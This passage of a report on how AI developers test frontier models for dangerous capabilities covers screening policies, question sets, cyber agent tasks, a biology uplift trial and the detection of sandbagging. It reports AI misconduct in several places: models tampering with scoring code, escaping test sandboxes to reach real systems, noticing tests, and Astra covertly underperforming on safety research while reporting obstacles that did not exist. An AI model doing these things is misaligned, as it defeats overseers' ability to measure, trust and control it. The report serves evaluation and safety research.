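The longer interval also made the time limit less useful as a separate safeguard. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it doubles in about three months and nearly quadruples in six. The six-month limit would therefore require a test at almost the same time as the 4x trigger, whereas the three-month limit required one about halfway to that point. The six-month limit would still be useful if effective compute grew more slowly, or if most of the improvement came after pretraining. But in the second case, it would also allow twice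 as much unmeasured improvement to accumulate as the three-month limit did.

### The rules in force in 2026

Developers now rely more on judgments about whether a model has changed significantly. Under the version of its policy effective from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If one regular report appears at the start of July and the next at the end of December, the information in the first could be almost seven months old by the time the second appears.

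Anthropic publishes analyses of individual models between reports. Its policy requires one when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing harmful goals of its own. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" in either case, so the company has to decide when an analysis is required.

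Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. After each later round of post-training, it checks whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its early warning tests. A later version needs another full assessment before release if its capabilities have materially increased and the company believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

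The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, adds a timetable for model reports. These reports record a developer's risk assessment and the measures it has taken. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies the Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It acts sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks. Reasons could include further training that changed the model's capabilities, a new connection to other OpenAI systems that made it more dangerous, or a serious incident.

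OpenAI considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception saves the company from rewriting a report that will soon be out of date, but release plans often slip, and the old report would then stay in place longer than expected.

The remaining exemption is for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code. It spares developers from repeating a long analysis for a minor variant or a weaker model. The exemption is sound only if the new model is compared with one that went through a full assessment. Otherwise, small differences could add up over a series of models until the latest was very different from any the developer had thoroughly examined.

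Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests at what it calls trigger points. These may include the release of an updated model, or when the company has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The tests help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or has to update the model report. A new release is easy to recognise, but someone has to notice the signs of a change in risk and decide that they are serious enough.

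### Testing before release and before internal use

A test just before release can come too late if the model already endangers its developer or outsiders during training and internal use. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with its unreleased model Astra. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that several days of internal tests and expert assessments had shown significant advances in cybersecurity. It had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities, and it formally classified the model as Critical more than three weeks later.

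Testing earlier has its own danger, because the tests give a powerful model something to attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In response, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for stronger monitoring and containment at all stages of training.

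Anthropic's 30-day rule covers models that only its own staff use, but it does not guarantee an analysis before staff start using them. The 30 days begin when the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, which may be some time after staff start using it. Anthropic also promises to review, in its next Risk Report, how it decided to use such models internally. The review could reveal a poor decision, but by then the model might have been writing code or running experiments for months.

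## Running the tests, from quick screens to full assessments

Anthropic and OpenAI both test models in two stages. They first run a quick, inexpensive, mostly automated screen, and bring in specialists only if its results give them a reason to. The two companies' screens measure different things.

### What sends a model to the second stage

Anthropic's 2025 triggers for a full assessment were a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Both measured how much a model had changed, so a model that met either one got a full assessment even if it still scored close to zero on the dangerous tasks.

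Before OpenAI releases a model that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, it runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and compares the scores with its indicative thresholds. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model.

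Suppose a test has a cutoff of 50%. If a model scores 5% and a successor with five times its effective compute scores 10%, Anthropic's rule requires a full assessment of the successor, while OpenAI's lets the advisory group stop there. If another model scores 48% and a small update brings it to 52%, OpenAI's screen flags the updated model, but Anthropic's doesn't unless the Responsible Scaling Officer orders an assessment.

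Under Anthropic's rule, testers spend effort on models that are obviously weak. OpenAI's rule depends heavily on where the cutoff is set, because a dangerous model that scores just below it may get no further testing. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives partly to check whether the automated tests are reliable.

A screen should err towards false alarms, which the experts correct in the full assessment. If a screen clears a dangerous model, no full assessment follows and the mistake goes uncorrected. The cutoff for a screen should therefore be well below the score at which the developer would call the model dangerous.

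Anthropic's full assessment had four parts. The company had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most serious threat models and left out none that carried substantial risk. It had to test for the skills those threats require and take outside testers' findings into account. It had to try to draw out the model's best performance. Finally, it had to forecast how much the model would improve by the next round of testing, since the finding had to hold until then. These forecasts were informal, and Anthropic hoped to improve them enough to rely on them when judging risk.

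### Question sets

The quickest tests to run are sets of written questions. A computer can put several hundred questions to a model and grade the answers within hours, so a developer can repeat the test throughout training. Preparing a set takes much longer, because someone has to write the questions and measure how well people do on them.

OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, on several question sets. One had 108 questions about laboratory protocols containing a serious error. Each question described what went wrong when someone followed the protocol and asked how to fix it. For comparison, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also answered the questions. More recently, SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2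 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

| Question set | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions (OpenAI, 2025) | 40% on average | Every model scored higher, including the older GPT-4o |
| Faulty protocols, 108 questions (OpenAI, 2025) | Median 42%, consensus 54% | All versions of o3 and o4-mini fell short of 54%, and only one version of o3 did better than 42% |
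| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (OpenAI, 2025) | 80th percentile of experts 63%, consensus 80% | o3 and o4-mini scored between the two baselines |
| Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio, 2026) | Experts 21.6% | GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% |

A low score on a well-made question set is good evidence that a model can't supply the knowledge it tests, but little evidence about neighbouring subjects. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and modestly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions. A developer that relied on any one of these sets would have misjudged how the model had changed.

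A high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the knowledge, and it may not even show that the model has it, because a model with internet access may look up answers to published questions. OpenAI guarded against this by keeping one set of questions unpublished and by reporting some results only for models without internet access. Looking up answers makes a model seem more capable than it is. When the goal is to rule out a dangerous ability, that error is less dangerous than one that hides the ability, but it can make a test useless too early.

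### Automated agent tasks

In an agent task, the model does the work instead of answering questions about it. Testers give it a computer, a set of tools and a goal, and software checks whether it reached the goal. A common form in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI tested o3 on more than 100 such challenges, with 16 attempts at each. It counted how many the model could solve if it had 12 tries, since an attacker can try again too. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

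1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a challenge once in twenty tries on average has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 tries. Given 12 tries at each challenge, o3 solved 89% of those at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level.

A cyber range is harder because the model has to navigate a whole simulated network on its own. OpenAI built one that imitated a small online shop and ran it in three versions. The model had only the goal in the first version, also had a rough plan in the second, and had part of the code needed for the attack in the third. No model succeeded in the first two versions, but o3 and o4-mini succeeded fairly reliably in the third. This result is more informative than a plain failure because it shows how much help the models still needed.

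Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 for OpenAI. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs also looked at why it failed, and found that it sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned a strategy that was working. The company concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Low scores on a graded series of challenges, with an explanation for the failures, are about the best evidence quick tests can give that a model is far below a danger threshold.

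By 2026 the leading models were doing far better. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, has a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 could complete it by April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

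Such scores don't prove that a model could carry out the real attack. The vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test were already public, so the model may have read about some of them in training, and finding a flaw doesn't show that the model can exploit it. Experience outside the test is more convincing. Anthropic has worked with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to find flaws in the browser. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities.

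A model can also get a high score by cheating. In one test, METR had o3 try to make a program run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, the model successfully tampered with the code that measured its score, for instance by making it record an implausibly short running time. METR counted these runs as failures, but it first had to notice the cheating, so even automated tests need people to read what the model did.

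This reading is part of why a serious round of agent tests takes weeks. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings after four days, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. In that time it ran question sets as well as agent tasks, and its virologists questioned the model by hand.

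Testers have to isolate agent tasks from the outside world, because a model that can break into a practice network may be able to break into a real one. This generally means cutting the test environment off from the internet and the developer's own systems, keeping working passwords out of it, and monitoring the model. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 then raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports a similar failure at OpenAI, whose agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also tests for this behaviour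 directly, and ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Despite this large improvement, 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios, so testers can't rely on the model to stay inside the test environment.

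### Expert work

Unlike a fixed test, specialists can follow up on a model's answers. If an answer is nearly right, they can ask the next question, point out the mistake or try another approach. They can also judge an open-ended plan that has no answer key. This makes their work especially useful for thresholds that concern new weapons.

In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams of experts spent 16 hours working with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report produced with any model so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.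 Anthropic found that the model was very good at searching the literature and running analyses, but often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

The low feasibility scores support a rule-out, because a model that could stand in for a leading specialist should help produce a workable plan. But they show only what these teams achieved in 16 hours, and a group with months might learn to work around the model's poor judgment. Operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools, could also have lowered the teams' scores. High scores would not have proved that the plans worked, since a plan that looks feasible to a grader may still fail in the laboratory.

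Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they couldn't have completed the task in the time allowed without the model. This is weak evidence because people can easily misjudge what they would have managed alone, and measuring that requires a comparison group that works without the model.

### The biology uplift trial

An uplift trial provides one by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest such trial of novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind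 and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone and received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

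Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). So few people finished that this difference means very little. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

The model group did somewhat better on individual tasks, with higher success rates in four of the five. The tasks included growing cells, handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group.

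Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They hadn't originally planned this analysis, but added it because low completion rates had made the planned comparisons uninformative.

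The trial therefore doesn't show that the models were dangerous. Its main comparison found no benefit, and the pooled interval includes values below 1, which would mean the models made success less likely. The models may not have helped more because they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups also considered YouTube more useful than any single model.

But the trial doesn't strongly rule out significant help either. The interval extends to 2.62, and a developer worried about mass-casualty weapons might well consider a novice significantly helped if a model made them two and a half times as likely to succeed. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.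 A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance would require more than 300 people in each group.

The trial also didn't require participants to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous process, as a real project would. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. More practised users might have got more help, although people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

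The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was available for only the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nearly six months after the final session, and developers had released newer models by then. The results could not rule out that those models gave novices much more help.

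The study was still a useful check on the quicker tests. The researchers had chosen models that did well on biology question sets, and o3 had beaten the average human score in virology, yet novices gained little from using the models. One possible reason is that experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. High scores on question sets can therefore overstate the danger. However, learning this took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and the models were soon obsolete.

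### When models pass the cheap tests

As with alert lines, a test can support a rule-out only while models fail it. Testers call a test saturated when scores are too high to distinguish between models, but it stops supporting a rule-out sooner, once models pass the cutoff. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the virology test leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the test can still rank models. But that score is almost three times the experts' score, so nobody could use it to argue that the model lacks a virologist's knowledge.

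This happened to biology tests early on. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its long-form questions on making biological threats were "reaching saturation" and that its models were close to being able to help novices. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic has said that its models couldn't give real help with dangerous biological research in 2025 tests, but that newer ones can handle far more complex work. Tests of independent work have had the same problem. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained in July 2026 that Anthropic's tests of this kind were fully saturated and that the company was relying on impressions instead.

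Developers can replace saturated tests with harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several older-style question sets alongside newer tasks such as predicting protein function. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes others. In one, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, and the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model has to invent methods in computational biology, and in a third it does simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

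Testing on unpublished results is a good way to stop a model from looking up the answers. But 21 results is a small sample, and OpenAI describes its two tests as exploratory. Before a low score on a new test can rule out a dangerous capability, someone has to establish how well specialists do on it and whether a person planning an attack would need the skill. The next model may already pass the test by the time that work is finished.

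Saturation also undermines the two-stage design. If every new model passes the quick tests, the first stage no longer filters anything and every model needs the slow assessments, which can take longer than the gap between releases. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it had released Mythos 5.2 by 10 November. An eight-week uplift trial that began when the first card was published would have finished its laboratory sessions in late October, after Opus 5.5 had appeared and about two weeks before Mythos 5.2, with the analysis still to be done.

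Comparing a new model with its predecessor is quicker than running a new trial, and it gives a specific reason for the finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argues that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold. But Anthropic had made its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and that uncertainty carries over to Opus 5.5. The comparison also assumes that the known weaknesses will continue to matter. Thezvi accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that this kind of exercise would give warning before someone found a way around the models' weaknesses. He also asked what score would have been high enough to cross the threshold.

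Developers can also stop claiming that a model is below a threshold. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's safety assessment could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI now treats GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. A developer that accepts that a model has crossed a threshold no longer needs tests to show otherwise. In biology, the developer must then determine whether the model can help experts create something new, which only the slowest and most expensive tests come close to measuring.

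## Making sure a low score means inability

A model's failure at a dangerous task supports a rule-out only if testers have excluded causes other than inability. The table lists the main ones, with a check for each.

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Test a version without refusal training, or count refusals separately |
| Poor prompts | Have experts try several prompts and keep the best one for each model |
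| Missing tools | Read transcripts to see where the model got stuck, then add the tools an attacker would have |
| Too few tries | Repeat each task and count how many the model solves at least once |
| Too little computation | Plot the score against running time or the amount of text produced, and raise the limit if the score is still climbing |
| Broken tasks | Confirm that a person or a known capable system can solve the task under the same conditions |
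| Sandbagging (performing below ability on a test) | Train the model on correct answers, and compare its scores when the same task does and doesn't look like a test of dangerous abilities |

### Refusals and broken tests

Refusals can put a model below a cutoff that it would otherwise exceed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, below the cutoff of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

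These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. OpenAI's correction is cautious because it counts every withheld answer as correct. In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio instead left out the questions the model refused, which assumes that it would have done about as well on those as on the rest. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, which also passes the cutoff.

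On OpenAI's 108 questions about faulty protocols, the same correction raised Astra's score only from 41% to 45%, still below the 54% cutoff, so refusals can't explain that low score.

A more direct check is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its Critical threshold in biology, because it trains its models to refuse many of the relevant requests. The helpful-only version scored lower than the ordinary version on predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40, with a cutoff of 0.60), but higher on predicting the results of an unpublished virology experiment (0.45 against 0.42, with a cutoff of 0.75). Different training can change more than a model's willingness to answer, so it is safer to test both versions and use the higher score.

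One of OpenAI's older biology tests shows how hard a low score can be to interpret. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 7.6%, but both versions of Astra scored zero. A generally stronger model shouldn't get worse at a task, and refusals are an unlikely explanation because the helpful-only version also scored zero. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of correct candidates from a label in the test software. This flaw would raise scores, so it doesn't explain the zero either. OpenAI has retired the test, and that zero should not count as evidence of inability.

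Other tests produce low scores because the tests themselves are faulty. OpenAI replaced a set of research questions after a review found that some of them were impossible to solve under the test conditions. It also found that the public grading software for a cybersecurity test couldn't reliably identify the cause of a software flaw, which limited how well any model could score. Testers can catch such faults by having a specialist do the tasks with the same files, tools and time limit as the model. This check doesn't work when a task is too hard for any available person or system, which becomes more likely as developers write harder tests.

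### Matching a realistic attacker

Anthropic's 2025 policy required its researchers to have enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do, though they didn't have to reproduce an attacker's whole effort. The company told them to assume that someone might steal the model or get around its refusals, and so to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability.

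Anthropic also promised to consider how much a model might gain from resources available to an attacker, such as expert prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for example by giving it tools and a place to keep notes. At a minimum, testers had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Beyond this minimum, the policy left a lot to the testers' judgment, since "consider" could mean running an experiment or making an estimate.

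Anthropic's tests had fallen short of this kind of standard before. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had left basic techniques out of some evaluations, including best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step. Neither requires retraining, so an attacker with ordinary access could have used both.

Anthropic had recorded the gaps in its internal report on the model, and it began to track such gaps systematically. It believed they had made little difference and may have been right, since models were much weaker then. But the best way to find out how much a missing technique would have added is to test the model with it, and Anthropic's disclosure reported no results from such a test.

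Even careful testers can choose the wrong prompt, because the best one for one model may be poor for another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found this when they measured how well models can tell tests from real use. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. Li and colleagues instead searched 20 questions for the best combination for each model, using a fifth of their data, and checked the choice on other data. In a trial with four models, this clearly improved the results for some, while GPT-5.4 did about as well with the old questions. They couldn't have known in advance which models would score too low with the old questions. A developer that reuses last year's prompts on a new model therefore risks underestimating it.

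### What better tools and methods are worth

The techniques an attacker might add, called post-training enhancements, are hard to compare because each improves different tasks. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The unit, compute-equivalent gain, is how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve as much without the enhancement.

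To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, a researcher measures how well a model trained with compute C performs with the enhancement. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute a model would need to perform equally well without it. The gain is C′ ÷ C.

For example, Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The tools therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

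The table gives some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. The training cost is a share of the compute used to train the original model, and the running cost is a multiple of the cost of running the model without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1x |
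| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | 1x |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5x to 50x |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10x |
| An agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80x |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200x |
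| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1x |

Most of these gains exceed the fourfold increase in effective compute that required a full assessment under Anthropic's policy. The comparison is imperfect, because a larger training run improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with some tasks. But a threat model often depends on one narrow skill, so an enhancement that improves only that skill could be enough for a model to reach the danger threshold.

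Attackers could also afford these enhancements. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. An enhancement at 0.1% of that cost would take $50,000 of compute, which far more groups can afford, although an attacker would also need skilled people.

The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, some of which mixed the effect of the enhancement with other differences between models. Researchers also can't simply multiply the gains together, because some techniques may overlap. Others do combine well. For example, cleaned data together with a majority vote over many answers gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests. Some techniques work better on larger models, so a gain measured on an old model may understate the gain on a new one. Because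 of this uncertainty, Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers act before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

These estimates are all for models from before 2024. Current models already reason step by step and use tools, so adding a calculator would help them much less. More attempts and longer runs still make a large difference. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios for OpenAI. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. With only one attempt at each, it would have solved about six.

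Testers need to repeat a failed task many times, because a few failures don't show that a model can't do it. If a model fails ten independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 failures, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

Time can matter as much as the number of tries. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. They gave Astra web access, research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no expert advice. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the browser's usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experiment doesn't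 separate the effect of the extra time from that of the helper agents, so it can't be used to calculate a gain like those in the table.

### How often models notice a test

All of these checks assume that the model performs as well as it can. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would violate that assumption, and a model could sandbag more selectively if it could detect tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. But a model can detect a test and still perform as well as it can, so evaluation awareness alone doesn't show that a score is too low.

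Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model did best within each of the American developers' model families. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't show how often they think about whether they're being tested when nobody prompts them.

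Researchers can estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Astra for OpenAI. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had found were not substantial evidence in either direction.

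Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. The laboratory Neo Research made the finding, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it notices tests, because it may notice one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason before answering mentioned tests less than 1% of the time. Different measures can also disagree. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, but an automated auditing tool gave the opposite result. Anthropic believed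 that the tool was wrong.

Awareness of being tested can also lower a model's score even when the model isn't trying to hide an ability. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases of real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

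The models' success seems to have depended on what they guessed the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test measured behaviour, and its cases only approximately matched real ones, so the figures don't apply directly to dangerous abilities. But a model could misread a capability test in the same way. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra often considered whether the task was intentionally impossible, and a model that believes this may give up early.

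### Whether testers can catch sandbagging

The most common check is to read what the model wrote. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model look for sandbagging and refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Thezvi objected that this might stop being true just when the danger became serious. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

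How reassuring it is to find no sandbagging depends on whether the monitoring would have caught it. OpenAI tested this by telling its models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, then checked their reasoning with a monitor designed to spot sandbagging. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. A part of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

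These models were following instructions, so the experiment shows what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which should make sandbagging easier to detect on tasks that require long reasoning. But models need to write down less and less of their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve math problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

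One model has already covertly underperformed without being told to. According to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The researchers then gave Astra matched programming tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when they were presented as work on making models more capable.

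Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model might find the safety tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. The motive matters a great deal for deciding how far to trust the model, but less for interpreting a test score. A developer that measured Astra's research ability using only the tasks labelled as safety research would have got a result more than a third too low.

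The researchers confirmed the problem by comparing scores, which also works when a model's reasoning shows no sign of it. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a similar design for dangerous abilities. The model does a harmless task twice, once with no label and once with a note that presents the task as a dangerous-capability evaluation. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging. Sandbagging is usually hard to measure because testers don't know the model's true ability, but here the score without the note provides a baseline. The comparison fails if the model recognises both versions as tests of something dangerous and sandbags on both.

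*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting sandbagging from a series of scores, without any access to the model. It treats the evaluation as a sequence of decisions by a model whose goal is to get through it. This is a simplified mathematical setting, and a real model might not behave as the theory assumes.

### What fine-tuning can recover

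The best evidence comparing these methods comes from a contest run by the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another had to find out which were sandbagging. Two had learned to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the organisers could verify their real ability. The other three performed normally but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

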